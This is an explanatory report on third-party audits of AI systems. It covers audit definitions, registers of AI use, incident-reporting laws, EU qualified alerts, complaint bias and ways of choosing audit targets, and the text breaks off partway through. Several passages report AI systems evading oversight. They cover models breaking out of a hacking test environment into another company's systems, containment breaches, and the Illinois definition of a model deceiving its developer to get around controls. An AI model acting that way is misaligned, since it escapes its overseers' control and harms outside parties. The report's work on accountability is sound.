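# Third-party audits of AI: choosing targets, setting scope and designing the audit market

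## What a third-party audit is and how audit systems differ

An audit compares what an organisation does, or how its product performs, with a stated expectation and reports how closely the two match. In a financial audit, for example, an accounting firm checks a company's accounts so that investors need not take the company's word for them. Regulators also rely on audits of farms, nursing homes and medical devices. Lawmakers and researchers have extended the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), including software that screens job applicants, facial recognition products, social media ranking systems and the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the organisation being examined (the auditee) nor its customer, and the purpose is usually to give outsiders grounds for believing something they cannot check themselves.

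*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit in general terms as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements that may come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. The audit scope specifies the sites, units, activities and period that the audit covers.

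### First, second and third parties

Auditors conventionally classify audits by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems by researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, gives the usual definitions. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products; in AI, an internal ethics team often does this. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines the product or hires someone to do so, as when a public agency tests for bias in software it is buying. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the task examines the product, usually under existing standards. One example in the paper is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. Another is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess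 the human rights effects of Facebook's entry into Myanmar.

These two examples differ in that Facebook chose its own examiner, whereas the FDA does not depend on the manufacturer to hire it. Raji and colleagues therefore also distinguish internal from external oversight. People with a direct employment or contractual tie to the auditee provide internal oversight, and people with no such tie provide external oversight. A consultant hired by the company can thus be a third-party auditor and still belong to internal oversight.

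ISO classes audits by certification bodies and regulators as third-party. It counts an audit as first-party even if someone outside the organisation performs it on the organisation's behalf. If a company pays one outside firm to run its internal audit and another to certify the company, only the second firm conducts a third-party audit.

Other writers define third-party audits more strictly. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, class hired contractors as second-party auditors and count only people with no contractual relationship to the target as third parties. Hartmann and colleagues (2024) use the same rule in *Addressing the regulatory gap*. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms to hire outside auditors, whom it calls independent, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classes their work as second-party. Calling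 a paid audit third-party can also draw criticism. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired outside researchers to audit its product and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many members of the research community behind the conference that published the study objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

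Experts also disagree about whether an investigation done without anyone's permission counts as an audit. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that courts used to predict reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Costanza-Chock and colleagues treat this as a leading example of a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that by convention it does not count as an audit. (Raji is an author of both papers.) *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the audit firm BABL AI, follows the convention because the kind of audit it describes requires formal access to the system.

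Lam and colleagues also offer a workable test of independence. An auditor qualifies if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays the fee but the auditor works under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. This seems better than relying on the definition of "third-party" to settle whether an auditor is independent. The strict usage would exclude ordinary financial audits, because the audited company pays for them. The broad usage includes them, but readers can then infer very little about an auditor's independence from the term and have to look at the arrangements.

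### Audits, evaluations and impact assessments

The meaning of "audit" is hardly more settled. Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) and "evaluation" interchangeably. These activities overlap in method and differ mainly in the question each one answers.

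*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. It defines "verification" as confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit may draw on both, and it produces assurance, which is a qualified party's conclusion that certain information is accurate or that a certain standard has been met. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly describes an evaluation as the test that an auditor runs on the model during an audit.

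Suppose a laboratory gives a model a set of expert-level virology questions and finds that it answers 70 percent correctly. This is a capability evaluation, with no pass or fail. Now suppose the developer has publicly promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60 percent. Someone who checks the score and the safeguards, then reports whether the developer kept its promise, has conducted a small audit. The audit uses the same measurement as the evaluation but adds a criterion and a conclusion.

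An impact assessment is an open-ended study of what a system might do to people. According to Lam and colleagues, it typically produces a prioritised list of risks, whereas an audit must reach a determinate result that others can act on. Raji and colleagues add that organisations usually carry out their own impact assessments, which cover the trade-offs behind releasing a product as well as the product itself. An audit gives up this breadth. An auditor who checks a hiring tool only against a rule about race and sex may never learn that the tool works badly for people with a speech impairment. Bogen places such inquiries on a spectrum from exploratory to specific. Specific inquiries are better at forcing action, while exploratory ones are better at finding harms that nobody foresaw, and she warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry. She treats independence as a separate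 dimension, since insiders and outsiders can each run narrow or broad tests.

None of these boundaries is strict. Raji and colleagues offer the Myanmar study as an example of a third-party audit, but its title describes it as a human rights impact assessment. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that ISO's certification standards reserve "audit" for examining processes and "evaluation" for examining products, a distinction that much of the scientific literature overlooks.

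The distinction matters for judging how much outside scrutiny AI companies receive. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party work on the most capable models as of December 2025. Most of it was capability evaluation, with a growing share of tests for tendencies such as deception. Few assessors looked at how the companies govern risk, and most had no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues define auditing as a combination of verification of a developer's claims, comparison with standards and deep access to non-public information. No work yet met that definition, although they saw early examples that came close.

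### Why policy overlooked outsiders

*Outsider Oversight* starts by noting that policy proposals mostly concerned audits that companies themselves would commission, pay for and control, although journalists, academics, regulators, civil society groups and specialised law firms had uncovered some of the most striking cases of algorithmic harm. Their findings had led to lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the withdrawal or redesign of products.

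Raji and colleagues find this assumption in how lawmakers and regulators wrote the rules. New York City's mandate for hiring tools and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 specified what an assessment should contain. The British data protection regulator's guidance even specified the types of graph to include. Such instructions suit someone who already has the company's data and cooperation, but do little for an outsider without them.

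The paper argues that relying on internal auditors has drawbacks. Internal auditors answer first to regulators and customers, and the people a system affects are often neither. A company that sells policing software attends to what the police want, while residents of the policed neighbourhood may want something different. Internal auditors can also come to focus on problems that are easy to measure, such as gaps in accuracy between groups, and neglect privacy or whether the product works. They also face conflicts of interest. The paper cites Google, which it says dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology central to its product plans.

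The proposals that included outsiders gave them a limited role. The draft Digital Services Act gave special access only to academic researchers. American bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission, which lacked the staff; the 2022 bill would have added 75 positions. Official auditors had also missed problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them in 2019, after an outside study called Gender Shades had found such differences in commercial products. Some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

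Whether the complaint still holds depends partly on the definitions above. The Digital Services Act is now in force and, as Bogen describes, requires annual independent audits of the largest platforms. But the platform hires the auditor, so these audits still count as internal oversight under the definition based on contractual ties.

### Five design features

The authors' remedy was to study how other fields organise their audits. They break the design of an audit system into five features:

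- Target identification and audit scope: the grounds on which someone or something becomes the subject of an audit, and how the criteria for that audit are set.
- Auditor independence, which depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether auditors must rotate off a client after some time.
- Auditor privileges, meaning special permissions and protections. Access to premises, records or systems is the main one; legal immunity and protection from retaliation are others.
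- Professional standards: rules about method and conduct, and about who is qualified to audit. Accreditation, the formal recognition of an auditor by an official body, belongs here.
- Post-audit actions, or what the auditor, the auditee and others must do with the results, such as fixing faults or publishing the findings.

They then apply these features to 13 audit schemes, nearly all American: two first-party, one second-party and ten third-party. Six of the third-party schemes give a fair idea of the range.

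| Scheme | How it selects targets | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements of public companies | Universal, yearly | Auditee | Sites, financial statements, governance frameworks |
| Medical devices (Medical Device Single Audit Program) | By risk | Auditee | Sites and documents |
| Telecommunications products already on sale | At random | Auditee | The product, in laboratory tests |
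| Nursing homes in Medicare and Medicaid | Universal, yearly | Regulator | Sites, clinical records, surveys, interviews |
| Drugs already on sale | By risk and by complaint | Regulator | Post-approval studies, clinical trials |
| Aviation safety disclosures | By complaint | Regulator | Documentation |

The medical device programme lets a manufacturer satisfy regulators in several countries with a single audit. In telecommunications, the private bodies that certify products under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules must also check samples after the products go on sale. For drugs, patients and health professionals report adverse events to an FDA database, and FDA staff decide which reports need further study. In aviation, a Federal Aviation Administration hotline takes protected disclosures from the agency's employees and from the companies it certifies.

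The most regular pattern is that the auditee picks and pays private auditors, who must hold some form of accreditation. This is true of all six third-party schemes with private auditors. In the four schemes with public auditors, the regulator picks and pays the auditor, and the comparison records no accreditation requirement. Accreditation seems to offset some of the auditee's influence over its auditor, and the evidence on who pays bears on whether it offsets enough.

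Public and private schemes also differ in how targets are selected. Four of the six private schemes are universal, meaning that every company or product under the rules is audited. These four cover financial statements, children's products, organic labels and California's greenhouse gas reports. Of the four public schemes, only nursing home inspections are universal, and in the other three, targets are chosen partly on the basis of complaints. Raji and colleagues attribute this to regulators' limited capacity. It suggests a trade-off in which a government can have everyone audited if industry pays, or can pay for the auditors itself and examine fewer targets. Thirteen hand-picked schemes are too few to establish this, and nursing home inspections show that a government can audit everyone at its own expense if it is willing to.

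All ten third-party schemes give the auditor access to something the public cannot see, though in one case this is only a product sample and in another it is patient records. Outsiders who examine AI systems mostly have no such right, which the paper describes as the most significant weakness of AI auditing at the time. Other features are much rarer. Only two of the 13 schemes, those for financial statements and greenhouse gas reports, require auditors to rotate, and only three of the ten third-party schemes are listed as requiring the results to be published.

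These codings are rough, and a single cell can mislead, since real schemes tend to mix rules that the comparison treats as separate. The comparison lists medical devices as risk-based, but in the paper's description every participant undergoes annual audits over a three-year cycle. Nursing homes are listed as universal, but inspectors come more often if a home performs badly or attracts complaints. Financial audits are not marked for disclosure, although according to the paper anyone can read the audit reports in a public database.

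### When a third-party audit is third-party in name only

Given this variety, Raji and colleagues warn that an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few obligations once the results are in. An outside firm's name is on the report, but the company has decided who looks, what they look at and what happens afterwards, as it would if its own staff did the work.

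The main example is HireVue, a vendor of automated job interviews, which commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed documentation for only one of the company's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue publicized the results itself and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The warning is about a combination of conditions, and payment by the auditee is only one of them. A public company also picks and pays its financial auditor, but it cannot decline to have an audit that year or tell the auditor to skip the liabilities, because law and professional standards fix most of what the auditor must examine. A federal board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. Congress created the board only after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor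 had been earning large consulting fees from the company. The comparison implies that an AI audit with the same payment arrangement could be quite different from the HireVue exercise if someone other than the auditee controlled its scope and access.

### What the comparison leaves open

Raji and colleagues call their evidence "necessarily selective and incomplete" because it comes from many unrelated fields, and for practical reasons they focus mainly on the United States. They group government inspections with private audits, arguing that both look for the same faults and that the research literature treats them alike. But an inspector with legal powers and a contractor with a client may respond to different pressures. Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as valuable but insufficient alone, and they take no position on whether reform should come through legislation, enforcement or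 self-regulation.

The comparison is also limited because it records which features a scheme has but does not measure how well the scheme works. For example, it shows that nursing home inspectors can read clinical records, but not how many neglected patients they find. The evidence on effects comes from separate studies, most of which examine one feature at a time, such as payment or training.

They acknowledge that the features may interact, which is probably the most serious gap in the comparison. They suggest that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent, since an auditor who fears losing the client has little reason to use it. Even full independence could likewise achieve little if the auditor is shown nothing important. If these interactions are large, a government cannot assemble a good audit system by taking the best-supported version of each feature from a different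 industry, and the comparison provides no way to tell how large they are.

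## How auditors learn which AI systems exist and which cause harm

Anyone choosing an audit target needs to know where organisations use AI and where that use causes harm. Regulators in older fields mostly know which organisations there are to audit, since nursing homes need licences and listed companies file accounts. With AI, a rejected job applicant may not know that software was used in the decision, and the regulator may not know either. Raji and colleagues therefore argue that organisations must publicly disclose the algorithms they use before outsiders can find the harms.

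### Registers and inventories of AI use

Outsiders have often pieced together information about AI systems and their harms from documents written for other purposes. Raji and colleagues give several American examples. A New York City law requires the police to publish information about their surveillance technology. Federal agencies must give notice when they create or change a set of records about identifiable people, and the notice may be a clue that an algorithm is behind the records. Algorithm Tips, a tool for investigative journalists, collects algorithms that public agencies use.

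A register made specifically to list AI systems should help auditors more. US federal agencies must list their AI uses each year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, up 105 percent from 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69 percent, calculated from a higher 2024 total.

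Neither figure measures growth in the use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to broader reporting, with no major change in actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also omits the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence community and, according to Brookings, AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department describes its own list as incomplete because of legal limits on sharing information.

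The entries have gaps. Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal process for any "high-impact" use, but Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had earlier found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Most entries for 2025 also omit details of how the agency obtained the system. This matters to auditors because the same vendor's product may be running elsewhere, and contractors had a part in 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details.

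Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. The label applies only if the AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, because such systems usually inform a human who then decides. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For 110 entries, the rules presume the use is high-impact but the agency decided it was not. An auditor could start with these two groups (up to 142 entries, since they may overlap), because in each case an agency exempted its own system from the stricter rules.

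Britain's register is much smaller. Central government departments, and their attached public bodies that deal directly with the public, must publish a record of each algorithmic tool covered by a national standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an account of the scheme on the OECD's website, counts 125 published records and reports that departments met a target of covering every such tool they had identified by March 2025. Nobody knows what share of all tools this is. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. The requirement is government policy, not statute, but a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funding for a tool. This is a sensible check, although it could miss a free chatbot or a feature that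 a vendor adds to software the department already owns.

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, goes further because its public database also covers private providers. The database will mainly contain systems on the law's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the obligations for those systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission also wanted to end registration for listed systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that this proposal failed and that these providers must still register, though with less information. Auditors can therefore at least see who claimed an exemption, as they can with the downgraded American entries.

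Even a complete register would not show which systems cause harm. Raji and colleagues observe that outsiders who know of a deployment still struggle to link it to known incidents, so they cannot tell which of several thousand entries to look at first.

### Complaints, insiders and researchers

Complaints from affected people can help narrow the list of systems to audit. American regulators collect complaints about drugs, medical devices and financial products. In 2022, Raji and colleagues found only ad hoc reporting of AI harms, which came to notice when someone raised them on social media or in the press. Affected people often lack the words to describe what happened and the evidence to prove it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, cannot see whether the lender's software also rejected similar applicants. Companies could help by telling people that an algorithm is in use and inviting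 reports, like the "How am I driving?" stickers on delivery vans.

Employees can see much more. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, employees can use a state hotline, and the largest developers must also run an anonymous internal process and send monthly updates to the person who reported. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it appears to exclude an engineer on another team who discovers a problem.

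Researchers who find flaws in AI products have trouble knowing whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with conventional security testing, which has rules for who is told about a vulnerability and when. When he found flaws in AI, he would write a paper and post it online. If other companies use a model through a programming interface, a flaw in it affects all of them as well as the developer, so one private email is not enough. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on the practice for software vulnerabilities. It adds a process for settling disputes, because people often disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour is a flaw.

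### Incident reports required by law

Complainants and researchers report voluntarily, but several laws now require developers to report. In July 2025 only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since adopted their own. The deadlines for California and New York below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news outlet The Paypers, and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster.

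| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |

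The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents with systemic-risk models (roughly the most capable ones) and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadlines in the last row come from *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practitioner's guide that restates the Commission's advice. Given the postponement, these deadlines presumably matter for most high-risk systems only from December 2027.

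The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Illinois defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning one that involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The third is a developer losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition excludes a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of people. It also excludes a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone, though an auditor would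 surely want to know about it.

The EU's definition is broader. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it includes serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify under the last of these. But this breadth makes the definition vague, and companies have complained that they cannot tell what many of the terms mean.

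Whether an incident must be reported can depend on such wording, as a case from July 2026 shows. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Had the Illinois definition been in force, it would probably not have covered the incident unless someone was injured or the deception clause applied.

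### Qualified alerts in the European Union

A company's own reports won't reveal problems that it fails to notice or chooses not to mention. The AI Act therefore gives independent experts a formal way to request scrutiny. The Commission appointed the 60 members of the Act's scientific panel in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

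The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for the systemic-risk category, which would bring stricter duties. Under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a point of contact at the provider.

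The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, under the implementing rule in SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It may first ask for more information. It must then either close the alert or launch measures, which range from requesting documents to evaluating the model and demanding corrective steps. The office must therefore make a decision on each alert, though not necessarily conduct an examination, whereas an ordinary complaint can sit in a queue for months.

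The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alerts. The panel has worked less formally, contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. The Office evidently does not need an alert to ask questions, so alerts may be most useful for risks that no company has reported.

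But the panel still needs evidence. In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the panel could find it hard to show that a developer had understated either one.

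### Whether reports predict real problems

Some evidence that signals like these are worth following comes from nursing homes. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints that officials had investigated predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. This is encouraging, since residents and their families are not experts either. The study does not show that uninvestigated complaints would predict performance as well.

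They also cite a finding that the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System predicts true safety concerns with new vaccines, but it comes from a 2004 review by David and Mark Geier, whose vaccine research other scientists have heavily criticised. Anyone can file a report to that database, whether or not the vaccine caused the illness, so a cluster of reports is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself.

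Who reports also matters. People are far more likely to pay the tax they owe if banks and employers report their income to the tax authority than if taxpayers report it themselves. Banks and employers have exact records and little reason to distort them. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a hospital or employer that uses a vendor's system and logs its errors, although it may have its own reasons not to report them.

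Some groups complain much less than others. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions through city 311 systems, the telephone lines and apps for reporting problems such as potholes and noise. Recent work found similar biases in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance. But an early study of the same database found, if anything, more complaints from minority neighbourhoods, so a regulator cannot assume that the bias runs in the same direction, even within one system.

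Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 20 percent of those in group A complain but only 5 percent of those in group B do. The regulator receives 200 complaints from A and 50 from B, although the tool harmed equal numbers in each. If *H* is the number of harms and *r* is the share that people report, the number of complaints is *C* = *r* × *H*. To find the number of harms, the regulator divides each group's complaints by its reporting rate, which gives 200 / 0.20 = 1,000 for A and 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 for B.

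Finding *r* is difficult. The regulator cannot work it out from complaints alone, because the counts would also be 200 and 50 if group A had suffered four times as many harms and both groups complained equally often. The regulator could survey a random sample of each group and ask who was wrongly rejected and who complained. If group B has 100,000 members, a survey of 5,000 would reach about 50 people who were wrongly rejected, of whom two or three had complained, which is far too few to estimate a reporting rate. The survey would give a much better estimate of the harm (50 in 5,000, or 1 percent), so for this one tool the regulator could do without the complaints. The correction is more useful if the regulator measures reporting rates once, in a large study, and applies them to many other systems.

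In doing so, the regulator assumes that people complain about a new system as readily as about the ones in the study. To compare the groups, it must also assume that about the same share of each group's complaints is unfounded. It also assumes that people know when a system has harmed them, since those who do not know will neither complain nor mention it in a survey.

An error in the estimated reporting rate also distorts the harm estimate more for the group that reports less. If the regulator puts group B's rate at 4 percent instead of 5, the estimate for that group rises from 1,000 harms to 1,250. A one-point error for group A, 19 percent instead of 20, raises its estimate from 1,000 to 1,053. If a group files no complaints, the estimate is zero whatever the rate. Raji and colleagues want an AI reporting system to adjust for different propensities to report and also to seek out reports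 from minorities, but only seeking out reports would help with a group that files none.

### The proposal for a national reporting system

Raji proposed a national incident reporting system for the United States in a talk previewed in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Reports of algorithmic harm would help prioritize audits. The plan also included a right of access to data and a board to oversee auditors. Raji suggested housing the system at the Federal Trade Commission, because it already had an incident database, a process for vetting outside auditors and enforcement powers.

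In the fuller 2022 version of the proposal, third parties would file complaints about algorithmic systems, and regulators would look for systems that drew repeated complaints. Regulators could then use contracts or bounties to have outside auditors examine those systems. The proposal is modeled on the FDA's database of adverse events, which the agency uses to flag products with repeated complaints for further review.

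Illinois has adopted a small part of this. Its emergency management agency must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the agency's annual public reports, which start in 2029, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so an outside auditor could not use them to pick a target. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that existing proposals differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals. Confidentiality is a likely source of conflict, because companies may report more candidly if their reports stay private, but outsiders looking for audit targets need names.

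The main objection is that notices and reports would overwhelm regulators and the public. Raji and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this. European privacy rules led websites to show so many consent pop-ups that users grew tired of them, with no meaningful gain in privacy. Some companies deliberately flooded users with pop-ups so that they would agree by default. A study of restaurant inspection found that published compliance notices did not reflect actual food safety. Inspectors also spent a disproportionate share of their time determining whether the notices were accurate, which left less time to look for hazards.

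The pop-ups show that users stop reading notices, which is a reason for caution about putting "report a problem" prompts on every product, but not evidence of how a regulator would cope with a database. A regulator could handle a large volume of complaints by looking for repeated complaints about the same system, without having to rule on each one. It could also set a high threshold, as Illinois has, but would then miss the cases that Raji had in mind in 2021, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. The EU's panel suggests another solution, in which experts sift the evidence and the regulator must decide promptly only on what they send.

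The restaurant study is harder to dismiss because a published notice affects a restaurant's trade, which gives owners a strong reason to contest it, and AI companies would have the same reason to contest published complaints. A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by using complaints only to choose audits and publishing nothing until the auditor had finished. But journalists and academics, who found many of the known harms, would then lose access to the complaints.

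## Rules for choosing which systems to audit

Registers, complaints and incident reports identify far more AI systems than auditors can examine. The US federal inventory alone lists several thousand uses, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most capable models employ only a few hundred people to do them. Regulators in other fields have long faced the same shortage, and researchers have tested several of the methods they use to choose targets.

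### Five selection rules

Under universal selection, auditors examine every organisation or product above a legal threshold. The regulator needs a list of everything above the threshold and enough auditors to cover it. It does not have to judge which ones are risky, and no company can avoid an audit by appearing safe. Anything below the threshold goes unaudited, however dangerous it is. If the budget is fixed, each audit must become shallower as the list grows.

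Random selection also requires a complete list of systems. Because the systems in the sample represent the rest, the regulator can estimate how common faults are among unexamined systems. But if serious faults are rare, most random audits find nothing and burden organisations that did nothing wrong.

In risk-based selection, a regulator uses a score or a rule of thumb to pick the targets most likely to fail badly. This method requires records of past failures, works best for faults that resemble earlier ones, and works badly if the targets supply false data. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, has long targeted sites with high injury rates. A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform argued that targeting by injury rate alone led the agency to many fully compliant firms and missed many that under-reported injuries or had hazards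 that had not yet hurt anyone. As a partial check, OSHA also targeted some workplaces that ignored its injury survey or reported very low rates. An AI regulator could similarly audit a few developers that never report an incident.

Selecting systems based on complaints can reveal harms that no risk score was designed to predict, but it misses harms that nobody reports. It also leads to too few audits of systems that affect groups who seldom complain.

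Finally, a regulator can leave the choice to its inspectors. They can use their experience and hints too vague to record in a database, but outsiders find such choices hard to check, and an inspector may favour friends or avoid difficult targets. Assessors of frontier models now choose in roughly this way. Brundage and colleagues report that these assessors consider a system's expected risk and how much they would learn, for example by trying a new type of access.

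### Ranking targets by expected benefit

A simple formula for ranking targets is

score = *p* × *h* × *r* / *c*

where *p* is the chance that an audit finds a serious fault, *h* is the harm the fault would cause, *r* is the share of that harm that a finding would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the audit. The score is the harm prevented per dollar spent.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot has a 30 percent chance of a fault that would do $10 million of harm. A finding would prevent half of the harm, and the audit costs $100,000. The chatbot's score is 0.30 × 10,000,000 × 0.5 / 100,000 = 15. Suppose also that a hiring tool has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would do $20 million of harm, a finding would prevent 90 percent of it, and the audit costs $50,000. The hiring tool's score is 36, so the regulator should audit it first, although the chatbot is three times as likely to be faulty.

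The formula is only as reliable as its estimates, which for rare catastrophes are mostly guesses. If a fault would cause $10 billion of harm, changing *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the expected harm from $10 million to $1 million, and there may be no record of past failures to show which probability is closer to the truth.

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 AI systems, of which 5 percent, or ten, have a serious fault, and it can afford ten audits a year. Suppose also that harm, preventable share and cost are the same for every system, and that an audit always finds a fault that exists. If the regulator picks systems at random, it will find 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 faulty systems a year on average, and in about 59 percent of years it will find none. If it uses a risk score to audit the ten highest-scoring systems, and 30 percent of those are faulty, it will find three.

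Choosing by score finds six times as many faulty systems as choosing at random, but a regulator that relies on the score alone learns little about the other 190 systems, seven of which are faulty. It could instead choose eight systems by score and two at random from the remaining 192. The eight would yield 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 faulty systems on average (if they are also 30 percent faulty), and the two would add a little under 0.1. The total of about 2.5 is half a faulty system a year fewer than choosing all ten by score, but the regulator can start building an unbiased estimate of the fault rate, meaning one that would be correct on average if the draw were repeated many times.

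Two random audits leave this estimate extremely imprecise because each represents 96 systems. Suppose the true fault rate across all 200 systems is 5 percent, and two of the eight high-scoring systems are found to be faulty. If both random audits are clean, the estimated rate is 2/200, or 1 percent. If one finds a fault, the estimate is (2 + 96)/200, or 49 percent.

Both random audits will be clean about 92 percent of the time. But even if 78 percent of the 192 systems were faulty, the regulator would see two clean audits about one year in twenty. After ten years and 20 clean random audits, it could rule out a fault rate above about 14 percent, with the same one-in-twenty chance of a misleading result, but only if the systems had not changed over that time. AI systems change much faster than that, so a regulator with ten audits a year should probably use its random picks to check for surprises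 and not expect a usable fault rate from them.

### How much inspectors know

The example assumes that the regulator can tell which systems are risky. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), tested whether a pollution regulator could tell which plants were risky. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and they required it to assign the extra inspections at random.

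*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes a study of 960 plants, half of them in the treatment group. In the year before the study, the plants averaged about 1.2 inspections each. The officials who decided whether to act against a plant did not know whether an inspection report came from a treatment or a control plant.

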